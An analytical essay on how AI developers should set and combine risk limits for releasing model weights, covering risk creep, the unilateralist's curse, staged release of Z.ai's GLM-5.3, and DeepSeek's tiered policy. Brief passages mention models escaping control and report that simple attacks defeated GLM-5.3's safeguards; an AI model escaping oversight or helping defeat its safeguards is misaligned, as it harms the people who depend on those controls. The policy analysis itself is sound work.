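The general scores in the *Inkling Model Card* (2026) make this conclusion plausible. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, Inkling scored 63.8%, compared with 82.7% for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and 89.5% for the closed GPT-5.6 Sol. But the choice and timing of the comparison matter. On MCP Atlas, a test of using outside tools, Inkling scored 74.1%, behind GLM-5.2 at 77.8% but ahead of the other four open-weight models on the card. GLM-5.2 had come out only a month earlier, so in May Inkling would have led the open-weight models on this test.

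These tests measure general ability rather than danger. The card gives no scores for dangerous biological or cyber abilities and doesn't define a "material" increase, so readers can't tell how much added risk the company would have accepted. For loss of control, the company used a different baseline. It compared Inkling with public frontier models and found Inkling materially less capable.

Thinking Machines Lab called it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, its ease of customisation or its accessibility could make harmful abilities meaningfully easier to use. This is a sensible check on the assumption that attackers could switch to another model. Inkling's size gives some reassurance, since even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of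 memory on specialised chips.

The company acknowledged that it had not decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage of access to the next, or how to measure society's readiness. Comparing a new model with other open-weight models also can't show that those models are acceptably safe. If their combined risk is already too high, a new model can be as safe as the others and still belong to a group whose risk society shouldn't have accepted.

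### Fixed and moving baselines

A developer that always compares its new model with the latest ones has a moving baseline. Suppose its policy lets each release raise the risk by up to 10% over the previous one. After eight releases, the risk can grow by a factor of 1.1⁸, or about 2.14, even though every release met the policy. If the imaginary developer's biology risk starts at 2 in 10,000 a year, the eighth release could take it to about 4.3 in 10,000, which is above biology's share of 4 in 10,000.

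The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases in risk over successive open-weight model releases can compound into a substantial increase in total risk, even when each increase seems acceptable.

A developer can also get around a limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps, as the blog post *marginal risk is bs* points out. A model that raised the risk by 46% would fail the 10% rule, but four successive releases that each raised it by 10% would all pass and produce the same total increase. Limiting the increase per year would stop a single developer from doing this. It would not control the total across developers, because ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% a month together raise it by about 10% a month.

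Moving baselines also let the least careful developer affect everyone else's decisions. Once it publishes a dangerous model, similar models from other companies appear to add little risk. Some companies' policies even let them weaken their safeguards after a competitor releases a comparable model without those safeguards.

With a fixed baseline, the developer compares every model with the same starting point, such as the tools available in 2023, so each new comparison includes all the earlier increases in risk. The Frontier Model Forum sees drawbacks to this approach. A developer that keeps to a fixed standard may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards and may be unable to sustain the standard unless the whole industry adopts it. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

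Researchers could partly avoid this last problem by recruiting a new group each year that works without AI but with current equipment. Otherwise, if cheaper equipment raised the success rate of people without AI from 5% to 7%, researchers comparing against 2023 results would wrongly attribute the extra two points to AI models. Keeping a group from using AI will get harder as ordinary search engines and laboratory software come with AI built in.

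A developer needs both comparisons, because the fixed baseline shows how much risk AI models now add in total and the moving one shows how much another release would change that total. In the earlier table, the best existing open-weight model adds 18 in 10,000 a year and the new model adds 2, so a developer that looked only at the 2 would not notice that the total had reached 20. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 therefore says that companies or regulators must set a stable limit on tolerable risk before they analyse marginal risk.

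### Adding up one developer's releases

Published weights count against the risk budget for as long as people run them, whereas a hosted model stops counting when its developer retires it. Suppose the imaginary developer publishes one model a year and people use each for four years, so four are in use at any time. If their risks add, each model is allowed only a quarter of biology's share, or 1 in 10,000 a year, and the highest uplift allowed per attempt falls from 2 to 0.5 in 100,000.

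The developer has to plan for this before the first release. If the first model uses up the developer's whole share of the risk, the developer can't publish another until people stop using the first, and nobody can be sure when that has happened. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can remove a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to many casual attackers, but determined attackers can still find copies.

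*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. With published weights, most of that preparation has to happen outside the company, for instance through better screening of DNA orders.

Testing errors also accumulate. If each of 20 models exactly at the threshold has a 2.5% chance of passing its uplift study, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

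*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) proves the general form of this result for AI systems that analyse data and receive repeated updates. It addresses the problem by setting one limit on the chance of ever approving a bad update and dividing that limit among all the updates. A developer that wanted at most a 5% chance of a wrong pass over 20 releases could allow 0.25% for each. Its uplift studies would then need about twice as many volunteers to keep the confidence intervals the same width.

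A release can also use several parts of the budget at once. If a published model adds a risk of 2 in 10,000 a year through biology and 3 in 10,000 through other kinds of harm, it takes up half of the imaginary developer's overall limit. The developer has already divided that limit among kinds of harm, and it must also make the marginal comparison separately for each, because a model that ranks below its competitors on average may still be the first open-weight model to give real help with pathogens.

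Separate budgets can miss disasters that combine several kinds of harm. A cyberattack on hospitals might kill 600 people, and an outbreak might kill 700. Neither alone counts towards the imaginary developer's limit, which covers only events that kill at least 1,000 people, but an attacker who caused both could kill more than 1,000. The developer would need a scenario for the combined attack and a share of the budget for it.

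### Adding up all developers

If ten developers each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, together they accept about 1 in 100 (1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 0.996%, if the risks are independent). Over ten years at that level, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5%, even though each developer can truthfully report that it kept within a limit that sounds strict.

The true total may be lower because the developers' risks are correlated. If all ten risks depend on one unknown fact, such as whether AI can teach a certain laboratory skill, the catastrophes tend to happen together or not at all. If they always happened together, the chance of at least one would be 1 in 1,000, the same as for a single developer.

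Misuse risks overlap for another reason, which is that an attacker usually needs only one model. Take the two open-weight models from the earlier table. The older one raises success in the laboratory from 5% to 5.9%, and the newer one raises it to 6%. If every attacker uses the better model, the two together raise success by 1 point. Whether a sum of separate estimates gives that answer depends on the baseline:

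| Baseline for each model | Older model | Newer model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.9 points | 1.0 points | 1.9 points |
| What was available when it came out | 0.9 points | 0.1 points | 1.0 points |
| The other model | none | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |

If each model's risk is measured against a world with no AI, adding up the results overstates the total, because the same help is counted more than once. Measuring each model against what was already available at its release gives the right total, but only if somebody records every increase, including those that developers dismissed as immaterial, which cause risk creep when nobody tracks them.

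The last row shows a weakness in the but-for test that the imaginary developer uses to decide whether its models contributed to an event. If two companies publish equally capable models, an attacker who used one could have used the other instead. Each company can then say that its model made no difference, although the attack would have failed without AI. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. No single mine was necessary to cause the cancer, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold each of them liable.

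A developer in this position should therefore also record its model's risk against the no-AI baseline. That figure would overstate the developer's effect on the total risk, but without it, several similar companies could each report that they had contributed nothing.

Overlap between models is less reassuring about loss of control, because that risk doesn't depend on an attacker choosing between models. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second such model could double the chance. They add that several escaped models might interact and make each other more dangerous.

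Overlap matters more when the separate risks are large. A reader of *marginal risk is bs* imagined developers that each had an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making it safe. The first such AI would decide the outcome. The chance of disaster would be 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two, and 89.3% with three. The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points, so a developer can join an extremely dangerous race and still report a small marginal risk.

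### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer tried to act in the public interest, too many models might be released. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value to society, with independent random errors that average zero, and acts if the estimate is positive. The action is therefore taken whenever the most optimistic member's estimate is positive.

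If p is the chance that one member wrongly judges a harmful action to be beneficial, the chance that at least one of N members does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single member would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member does so rises to 29% with two members, about 50% with four, and 82% with ten.

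This fits open weights fairly well, because a single developer can make a dangerous ability available to everyone and nobody can reverse the release. Developers also have commercial reasons to be optimistic, which the model leaves out. But they often use similar tests, so they may make similar mistakes. That makes it less likely that one developer is far more optimistic than the rest, but more likely that all of them are wrong together.

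A moving baseline makes the unilateralist's curse worse. Once the most optimistic developer publishes its model, that model becomes part of the baseline, and more cautious developers may find that their own models now add little risk. One company's error can therefore justify a series of releases.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including having members of the group share their evidence and reasoning, though this may not produce agreement and can spread dangerous information. Each member can also require a higher estimated value before acting. In an example where the true value is as likely to be positive as negative, the best threshold rises from zero for one decision-maker to 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

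A developer that follows this advice would ask why other companies with similar models have not released their weights. It may learn little from the answer, since many companies keep weights private to protect their revenue. But if others held back after finding a specific danger, the developer should want to know about it before releasing its own model.

Groups can also decide together. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975. A majority vote works well in the model because the middle estimate determines the outcome, so a single extreme error has little effect. Requiring unanimous approval would let the most pessimistic member block a beneficial release. A vote among developers would also leave out the people who bear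 most of the risk.

National laws can stop companies within a country from acting alone, but Bostrom and colleagues observe that the unilateralist's curse may then arise among countries instead. The country with the most favourable view of a release is the most likely to permit it, and people everywhere can then download the weights.

The main objection is that society often benefits from people who ignore the majority. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, but he did, and the papers revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember than harmful ones. They also accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in periods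 when people deferred too much to authority. Neither point settles whether AI developers are now too willing to publish or too reluctant, but the curse becomes a greater concern as more companies can build dangerous models.

### Sharing a society-wide tolerance

A limit on all developers together would deal with these problems more directly. Suppose a public authority decided that all developers' models combined may carry at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Ten developers with equal shares would each get 1 in 10,000, a tenth of what the imaginary developer allows itself.

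Equal shares are simple, but a company could double its share by splitting in two. Newcomers would also need a share, and the existing developers might have already used all of theirs on released weights, which they can't withdraw. The authority could keep a reserve for newcomers, but this would mean stricter limits for everyone else.

It could instead give larger shares to models with greater public benefits, but it would then have to judge those benefits, and developers would exaggerate their own. An auction, like those some governments hold for pollution permits, would avoid that judgement but favour companies that charge for their models over those that give the weights away. Under any of these systems, a host could return its share when it retired a model, while a publisher would need to keep its share for as long as people used the weights.

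Overlap between models also makes it harder to divide the risk tolerance among developers. If the authority counted the full risk of each of two interchangeable models, it would count the same risk twice. It could instead count only the risk each release adds, so that the first developer to publish a dangerous ability would use a large share of the tolerance and later ones very little. This would reward companies for waiting, which might be useful. However, one developer outside the system could use up the whole tolerance and leave the others with nothing to divide.

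No body currently divides a global risk tolerance among developers, and none has authority over every developer that could publish a frontier model. Williams and colleagues warn that a gradual rise in risk may go unnoticed unless a regulator or other body monitors the total. That body would need comparable estimates from every company, but companies use different tests and baselines, and some have commercial or security reasons to keep their results private.

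There is some agreement that common standards would help. Tse and colleagues report that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI sees an urgent need for shared, standardised risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum still regards the choice of baseline as an open question that would benefit from a common industry approach. Agreeing on how to measure risk would make a shared limit easier to enforce, but governments would still have to agree on how large it should be and who gets to use it.

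A developer acting alone could assume that nine others like it exist and cut its own limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the other nine kept theirs at 1 in 1,000, the combined limit would fall only from about 10 in 1,000 to about 9.1 in 1,000.

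## Combining the limit and the thresholds in a release decision

Before releasing a model, a developer can compare the model's test results with its thresholds. It can also add the model's estimated risk to that of its other models and compare the total with its overall limit. These checks can give different answers, so the developer needs a rule for combining them, and it should choose the rule before it has any results. Otherwise, as Koessler and colleagues warn, it will have a strong incentive to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable.

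### Four possible rules

The simplest rule is to release any model that passes its thresholds. Staff can apply it quickly, and outsiders can repeat the tests. But the thresholds stay the same when more people attempt attacks or the developer releases more models. A host can partly make up for this by watching for misuse and restricting the model, so thresholds alone may be enough for many hosted models. They may also be enough for open-weight models far behind the frontier, for which Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures such as simplified evaluation.

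A developer could instead ignore the thresholds and compare its estimate of total risk directly with the overall limit. Koessler and colleagues found that this is the most common way to use risk limits in other industries. The estimate covers every model and every change in the outside world, and it lets a developer measure risks from hacking and biology in the same unit and put its safety effort where it prevents the most harm. But the estimate is easy to lower. If a risk model multiplies four uncertain quantities, reducing each by 30% cuts the result by about three-quarters (1 − 0.7⁴), and each reduction might look reasonable by itself. Relying on the limit alone suits industries with long accident records, which can show that an estimate is too low, but AI developers have no such records for catastrophes.

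Requiring a model to pass both checks makes the developer less likely to release a dangerous model but more likely to withhold a safe one. Suppose each check wrongly passes 20% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 20% of safe ones. If the errors are independent, a developer that requires both will release 4% of dangerous models (0.2 × 0.2) and withhold 36% of safe ones (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). The real reduction in dangerous releases will be smaller because the test scores compared with the thresholds also go into the risk estimate. If evaluators fail to draw out a model's full ability, both checks will be too favourable.

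A developer should require a model to pass both the risk limit and the capability thresholds before it publishes the weights. Koessler and colleagues would object to making risk estimates part of a strict rule while they remain unreliable. They would even let a company keep a capability threshold that seems to permit too much risk, if the capability is very beneficial or the company has good reason to doubt the estimate. That is defensible for a hosted model, but Tse and colleagues warn that estimates of residual risk are more uncertain for open weights, which is a reason to want more protection against error. Requiring both checks provides some, because the risk estimate can then stop a release but can't authorise one by itself. Koessler and colleagues also see a use for direct risk estimates when capability thresholds are badly set or out of date, and the developer can't correct either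 mistake after publication.

The remaining option is to weigh each release's added risk against its added benefit. Tse and colleagues favour this approach and accept that different actors will reach different conclusions about the same model. It suits a public authority that answers both to the people who would benefit and to those at risk, but it is a poor way for a company to decide whether to exceed its own limit. If the company considered the benefits of AI when it set the limit, it would be counting them twice, and a company can nearly always describe its latest model as unusually beneficial.

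Benefits should still influence decisions when the risk is below the limit. A developer might decline to publish a model that carries a small risk and offers almost nothing new. It might also publish a model rather than host it if both options stay within the limit and many hospitals need to run the model on site.

Some developers might want to offset a risk instead. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle, "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a risk if it has already reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. A developer could, for example, pay for DNA screening in countries that lack it and then publish a somewhat more capable model. But it would need to guarantee that funding for as long as people could use the weights.

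Ziosi and colleagues also found no settled method for combining very different risks into one decision, or for deciding whether a single unacceptable risk should rule out a model. Under the imaginary developer's budget, a single unacceptable risk does rule out a model, so one that exceeds biology's share fails even if its other risks are tiny. The developer may move part of the budget from one kind of harm to another, but only before it sees the model's results.

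### When the checks disagree

A developer can release a model that passes both checks. If the model fails both, the developer has to withhold it, or reduce the risk and assess it again.

A model can pass its thresholds while the estimated total risk exceeds the limit. Suppose the imaginary developer tests a model whose highest plausible uplift is 1.5 in 100,000 per attempt. This is below the threshold of 2 in 100,000 for published weights, and with 20 attempts a year the model would add at most 3 in 10,000 to the yearly risk. But if an earlier open-weight model already uses 2 in 10,000, the total could reach 5 in 10,000, and biology's share is only 4 in 10,000. The developer calculated its threshold as if it had no other models. (These numbers are invented, like all those in the example.)

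The threshold may also be too loose. If people now made 60 attempts a year instead of 20, the same model could add 9 in 10,000 to the risk even if earlier releases added nothing, and the threshold would have to fall to about 0.7 in 100,000. In both situations the developer should keep the weights private. If earlier releases have used up the budget, the developer then has to wait until people stop using them or outside defences improve. If the threshold is too loose, the developer should also re-examine every model that passed under it, since it can still strengthen the safeguards on the models it hosts.

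The opposite conflict is harder to handle. Suppose a model raises the success rate in the laboratory by 0.3 percentage points, above the threshold of 0.2. Since the developer set that threshold, governments have improved DNA screening, and the developer's risk staff now think someone who succeeds in the laboratory has a 1 in 200 chance of going on to kill 1,000 people, down from 1 in 100. The model would then add a risk of 3 in 10,000 a year (20 × 0.003 × 0.005), which is within biology's share, so the old threshold is out of date.

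The arithmetic would be the same if nothing had changed outside the company and someone who wanted the launch to go ahead had halved the figure. Even honest staff might do this, because a week before a launch they will search hard for reasons the threshold is too strict and hardly at all for reasons it is too loose. So the model should fail for now. The developer can revise the threshold through its normal process and then reconsider the model. If screening really has improved, the harm from waiting is a few months' delay.

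### Who may change each number

A developer has to update its numbers as evidence arrives, so it can't simply freeze them. It can, however, separate the people who change a number from the people who gain by changing it. One reasonable division is as follows:

| Number | Who may change it | When | What the developer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall limit | A public authority or, until one acts, the company's board after outside consultation | At a fixed yearly review, never during a release decision | The old and new limits, the reasons, and the views of those consulted |
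| Shares for each kind of harm | The board | At the same review | What moved, and which products benefit |
| Thresholds | Risk staff propose changes, and reviewers independent of the product team approve them | Tightening at once, loosening after a three-month delay | The risk model before and after, the new evidence, and any dissent |
| Estimates such as attempts per year | Risk staff, with outside specialists | Whenever evidence arrives | The source, the date and the effect on every threshold |

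The delay applies only to loosening a threshold because wrongly loosening one for a day can let the developer publish weights it can never withdraw, while wrongly tightening one for three months only delays some releases. Estimates need as much scrutiny as thresholds, because forbidding last-minute changes to a threshold provides little protection if anyone can still revise the estimate behind it.

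Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of whether cumulative growth in capability has changed the right threshold for release. They also recommend retesting the affected parts of a model after material changes to its training data, later training methods, architecture, use of tools or form of release. The form of release matters here because a developer that has approved a model for hosting hasn't yet assessed it for publication.

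### What waiting is worth

After a failed check, the developer can still publish the weights later, so waiting has a value of its own. A small calculation can show this, using invented numbers that are separate from the running example.

Suppose a model would stay useful for five years, and releasing it would bring benefits worth 10 units a year. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it would also do harm worth 30 units a year. A year of further study would reveal whether it is dangerous.

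If the developer publishes the weights now, the expected value is 5 × (10 − 0.2 × 30), or 20 units. Waiting a year and publishing only if the model proves safe gives up a year of benefits but avoids all the harm, so the expected value is 0.8 × 4 × 10, or 32 units. Waiting is therefore worth 12 units more than publishing now, although publishing now is still better than never publishing.

The result is different for a model that the developer can withdraw. Releasing it immediately is worth 4 units in the first year and 32 over the other four, because the developer shuts it down if it proves dangerous. The total is 36 units, so the developer shouldn't wait. The same uncertainty about a model can therefore justify hosting it today but withholding its weights.

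With these numbers, publishing immediately is better than waiting if the chance of danger is below about 9%. Waiting also has value only if the developer learns something. If it found no new evidence during the year and then published anyway, the expected value would be 16 units, less than if it had published at the start. A developer that postpones a release should therefore say which question it is trying to answer and how.

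Delaying a release can harm defenders. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after the safeguards on American frontier models had blocked its requests. If Z.ai had still been withholding that model, Hugging Face would have needed another. After a year's delay, newer models may do most of what a withheld model can do, so publishing it may bring less benefit as well as less additional risk.

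### Tiers, zones and staged release

A developer that isn't ready to publish the weights can still provide access in several ways. Tse and colleagues link these to three zones of risk. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even from maliciously modified versions of the model, and the developer can publish the weights with documentation and whatever monitoring remains possible. In the red zone, the model has crossed a red line, an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable, and the developer suspends the release until it re-evaluates the model.

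A yellow zone between them covers risks that are tolerable only with additional safeguards. The developer can vet users, release the model in stages or host it while considering whether to publish the weights. This zone is the most difficult for open weights. Tse and colleagues note that the usual measures for yellow-zone models, such as identity checks and filters on requests and answers, depend on control that the developer loses when it publishes the weights.

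A developer should therefore publish a yellow-zone model's weights only if the earlier stages of release have moved the model into the green zone. Vetted access and hosting can do this by producing evidence or giving defenders time, but they don't make the weights themselves any safer. The framework's wording is looser, since it lists staged release as a treatment for yellow-zone models without saying what must change before publication.

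If new evidence moves a model into the red zone after its release, Tse and colleagues can suggest only measures that others would have to take. For example, hosting platforms could remove copies, and DNA suppliers could tighten their checks.

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes similar tiers, under which most models would remain open. When a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, approved researchers could download it under rules like UK Biobank's for medical data. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving its weights. The paper acknowledges that these arrangements cost money to run. It also raises the possibility that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which it describes as a natural consequence of a robust policy.

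Approved downloads are riskier than they may appear, because one leaked copy has about the same effect as publishing the weights. Suppose each approved laboratory has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking the weights. With 20 laboratories, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10% (1 − 0.995²⁰). With 200 laboratories, it is about 63%. A sandbox avoids this danger, though researchers who need to change the weights freely may find it too restrictive.

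Each stage should also give the developer information it needs for the next decision. Vetted specialists can look for dangerous abilities that the developer's own tests missed. A hosted service shows how people try to misuse the model and how often. But attackers who expect the host to watch them may stay away until the weights are public, so seeing little attempted misuse during hosting is only weak evidence that releasing the weights would be safe.

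### Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because of the model's hacking ability. By their account, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then broadened access, including through a programming interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

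The model's abilities explain the caution. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but its score on ExploitBench, a test of attacking real software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. On ExploitGym, a similar test, it solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours each, while GLM-5.2 solved 39. The improvement was at least partly deliberate, since Axios reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities.

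During the delay, Z.ai reserved the most sensitive attack functions for vetted partners and trained or configured the model to reject malicious requests, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI says in the article that he knows of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory publicly gave safety as a reason for delaying open weights. The delay was a step forward, because many developers publish the weights on the day they announce a model.

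Z.ai released the weights on the evening of 28 August. It said it had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's cyber abilities, according to the Chinese news report IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The licence requires a security review only for organisations with yearly revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, so it may influence large cloud companies but won't restrain criminals.

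Z.ai had announced the length of the delay at the start, before the extra evaluation was finished. Neither the model card nor the framework specifies a result that would have made the company keep the weights private. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether GLM-5.3 could have failed the evaluation, or whether Z.ai had already decided to release it and was using the time to prepare.

Later tests suggest that the added safeguards achieved little. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, ran simulated attacks on GLM-5.3 and found that simple methods defeated its safeguards at least 64% of the time, and in some cases every time. They judged that the release made malicious actors significantly more capable, though it also helped defenders. Z.ai had acknowledged in August that it couldn't control how people used or modified the published model.

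The delay may have done more good by giving vetted partners two weeks to use the model before attackers could download it, though two weeks is a short time to find serious flaws and repair them across many organisations. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those at OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Those companies can still change who has access, but Z.ai's control over access to GLM-5.3 ended on 28 August.

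### The imaginary developer's decision

The imaginary developer's evaluators have modified its model as a skilled attacker might. They estimate that the modified model raises an attempt's chance of success by 1 in 100,000 compared with the tools attackers already have, with an upper bound of 5 in 100,000. Both figures are based on tests of separate steps and expert judgement, not a laboratory study. The developer has no other models in use. The table also includes approved downloads, with the leak rate of 0.5% per laboratory, and assumes that any leak happens at the start of the year and reaches every attacker.

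| Form of release | Attempts helped per year | Yearly risk, best estimate | Yearly risk, upper bound | Upper bound within biology's share of 4 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted only | 1 | 0.1 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Hosted, with downloads for 20 laboratories | 2.8 | 0.3 in 10,000 | 1.4 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Hosted, with downloads for 200 laboratories | 13 | 1.3 in 10,000 | 6.5 in 10,000 | No |
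| Published weights | 20 | 2 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | No |

On the best estimate, publishing the weights would use only half of biology's share of the developer's risk limit. At the upper bound, it would add a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, which is the developer's entire limit for all kinds of harm. Before testing the model, the developer decided to use the upper bound for publication decisions, so the weights do not qualify for release.

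Hosting the model passes comfortably, since even at the upper bound it adds a risk of 5 in 100,000 a year, an eighth of biology's share. It would still pass if people made 40 attempts a year and the safeguards stopped only 90% of them, because the risk would then be 20 in 100,000 a year (40 × 0.1 × 0.00005).

Letting 20 laboratories download the weights also passes in the first year, but the chance that somebody has leaked the weights grows to 39% by the fifth year. This raises the upper bound to 4.2 in 10,000, just over biology's share. The leak rate is little more than a guess. If it were 2% per laboratory, this option would use almost all of biology's share in the first year.

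The developer decides to host the model, offer researchers a sandbox and withhold the weights. This decision hurts some people, especially those who can't send their data to an outside company. The developer would reconsider if better evidence brought the upper bound down to 2 in 100,000. Stronger defences could lower it by the same amount if they cut the chance that someone who succeeds in the laboratory goes on to kill 1,000 people from 1 in 100 to 1 in 250. Smaller improvements in both would also be enough, for instance if the evidence lowered the upper bound to 4 in 100,000 and the defences then halved it.

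These figures assume that the developer will publish only this model. If it published one model a year, as in the earlier calculation, each model could use only 1 in 10,000 of the yearly risk, and this one would fail even on the best estimate.

### What a decision record should contain

An outsider can check such a decision only if the developer writes down how it was made. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) recommends documenting the process, the options considered and the reasons for the choice. It recommends making much of this public, but lets developers share details that could help attackers only with auditors and other suitable parties.

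Some developers organise their reasons as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ziosi and colleagues caution that a safety case can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety when the risks are numerous or hard to model. A useful record therefore shows where the argument is weak, and gives enough detail for a critic to change an assumption and recalculate the result. It should contain:

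- the exact version of the model, and every form of release the developer considered, including those it rejected
- the overall limit, the harm and period it covers, the share for each kind of harm, and how much of each share earlier releases already use
- the thresholds, the risk model behind them, the rule for combining them with the limit, and the date and reason for every change since the last release
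- the attackers the evaluators had in mind, with their skill, money and time, and how the evaluators modified the model to imitate them
- all test results, including unfavourable and abandoned tests, and which of them outsiders have repeated
- the baseline for the added risk, together with the risk compared with having no AI at all
- the safeguards the developer counted, and the evidence that they would survive in the hands of someone with the weights
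- the best estimate, the upper bound, the assumptions that affect them most, and the known risks that nobody could measure
- the benefits that depend on publishing these weights now, and who would lose by a delay
- the people who made the decision, their financial interest in it, and any objections from staff or outside reviewers
- the evidence that would change the decision, the date of the next review, and the plan if a published model proves more dangerous than expected

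## What developers' policies and the law say

None of the six company policies in the table below states how likely a catastrophe may be before the company stops releasing models. Some describe the harm they are meant to prevent, and some set test-score thresholds, but none derives those thresholds from a limit on risk. The companies differ more on whether publishing a model's weights requires a separate decision from the one to host the model.

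| Developer and version of policy | Overall limit on risk? | Thresholds tied to a limit? | Publishing treated separately from hosting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | Red lines, but no numerical limit | Only in the top two of three tiers | Yes, with separate tests and approval |
| Meta, April 2026 | No, "acceptable levels" are undefined | To described catastrophes, not to a probability | In testing, but not in the thresholds |
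| OpenAI, April 2025 | A severity, but no probability | To that severity only | No separate threshold |
| xAI, August 2025 | No | No, although the thresholds are numerical | No separate threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No | To described paths to harm | No separate threshold |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No | To described dangers | It doesn't publish its frontier weights |

### DeepSeek's three tiers

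On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek released a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. The company repeated its commitment to open weights but set out, for the first time, when it would keep a model's weights private. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation here means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale, or swaying someone who makes very important decisions. In each area, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for a given form of release make the risk acceptable.

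DeepSeek approves hosting and publication separately, so a model cleared for its website isn't automatically cleared for download. The filters on DeepSeek's servers don't come with the weights (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*), so when DeepSeek plans to publish a model, it tests the model without those filters in all four areas.

The company then places the model in one of three tiers in each area, by comparing it with other companies' models:

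- L1 is for a model weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may host it and publish its weights after an ordinary assessment.
- L2 is for a model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to the red lines and apply safeguards, preferably ones that still work after publication. It must also finish the tests without filters, consider a staged release and get approval from its ethics committee.
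- L3 is for a model that matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless its analysis shows a safety margin between the residual risk and the red lines, which it must document internally. The ethics committee must approve this release too.

A single area can put a model in the strictest tier even if the model trails the frontier on average, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

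DeepSeek took its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is separate from the one Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. The four areas have five red lines between them, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). They define a risk by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the abilities that make the harm possible. If DeepSeek finds the residual risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

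For each hazard, DeepSeek's staff record the severity and likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. Recording both contributions is good practice, but DeepSeek has set no numerical limit on cumulative risk.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists the teams they come from: management, security, legal, policy, model development, product and operations. The committee may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. DeepSeek keeps model evaluators separate from the staff who manage releases, which is a real protection. The committee is less independent, because some of its members run the business or build the products that benefit from a release.

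L3 is the strongest part of the policy because it compares a model's risk with a red line and requires a margin. L1 includes no such comparison, so if the strongest open-weight model is already too dangerous, DeepSeek can publish a slightly weaker one without analysing the red lines.

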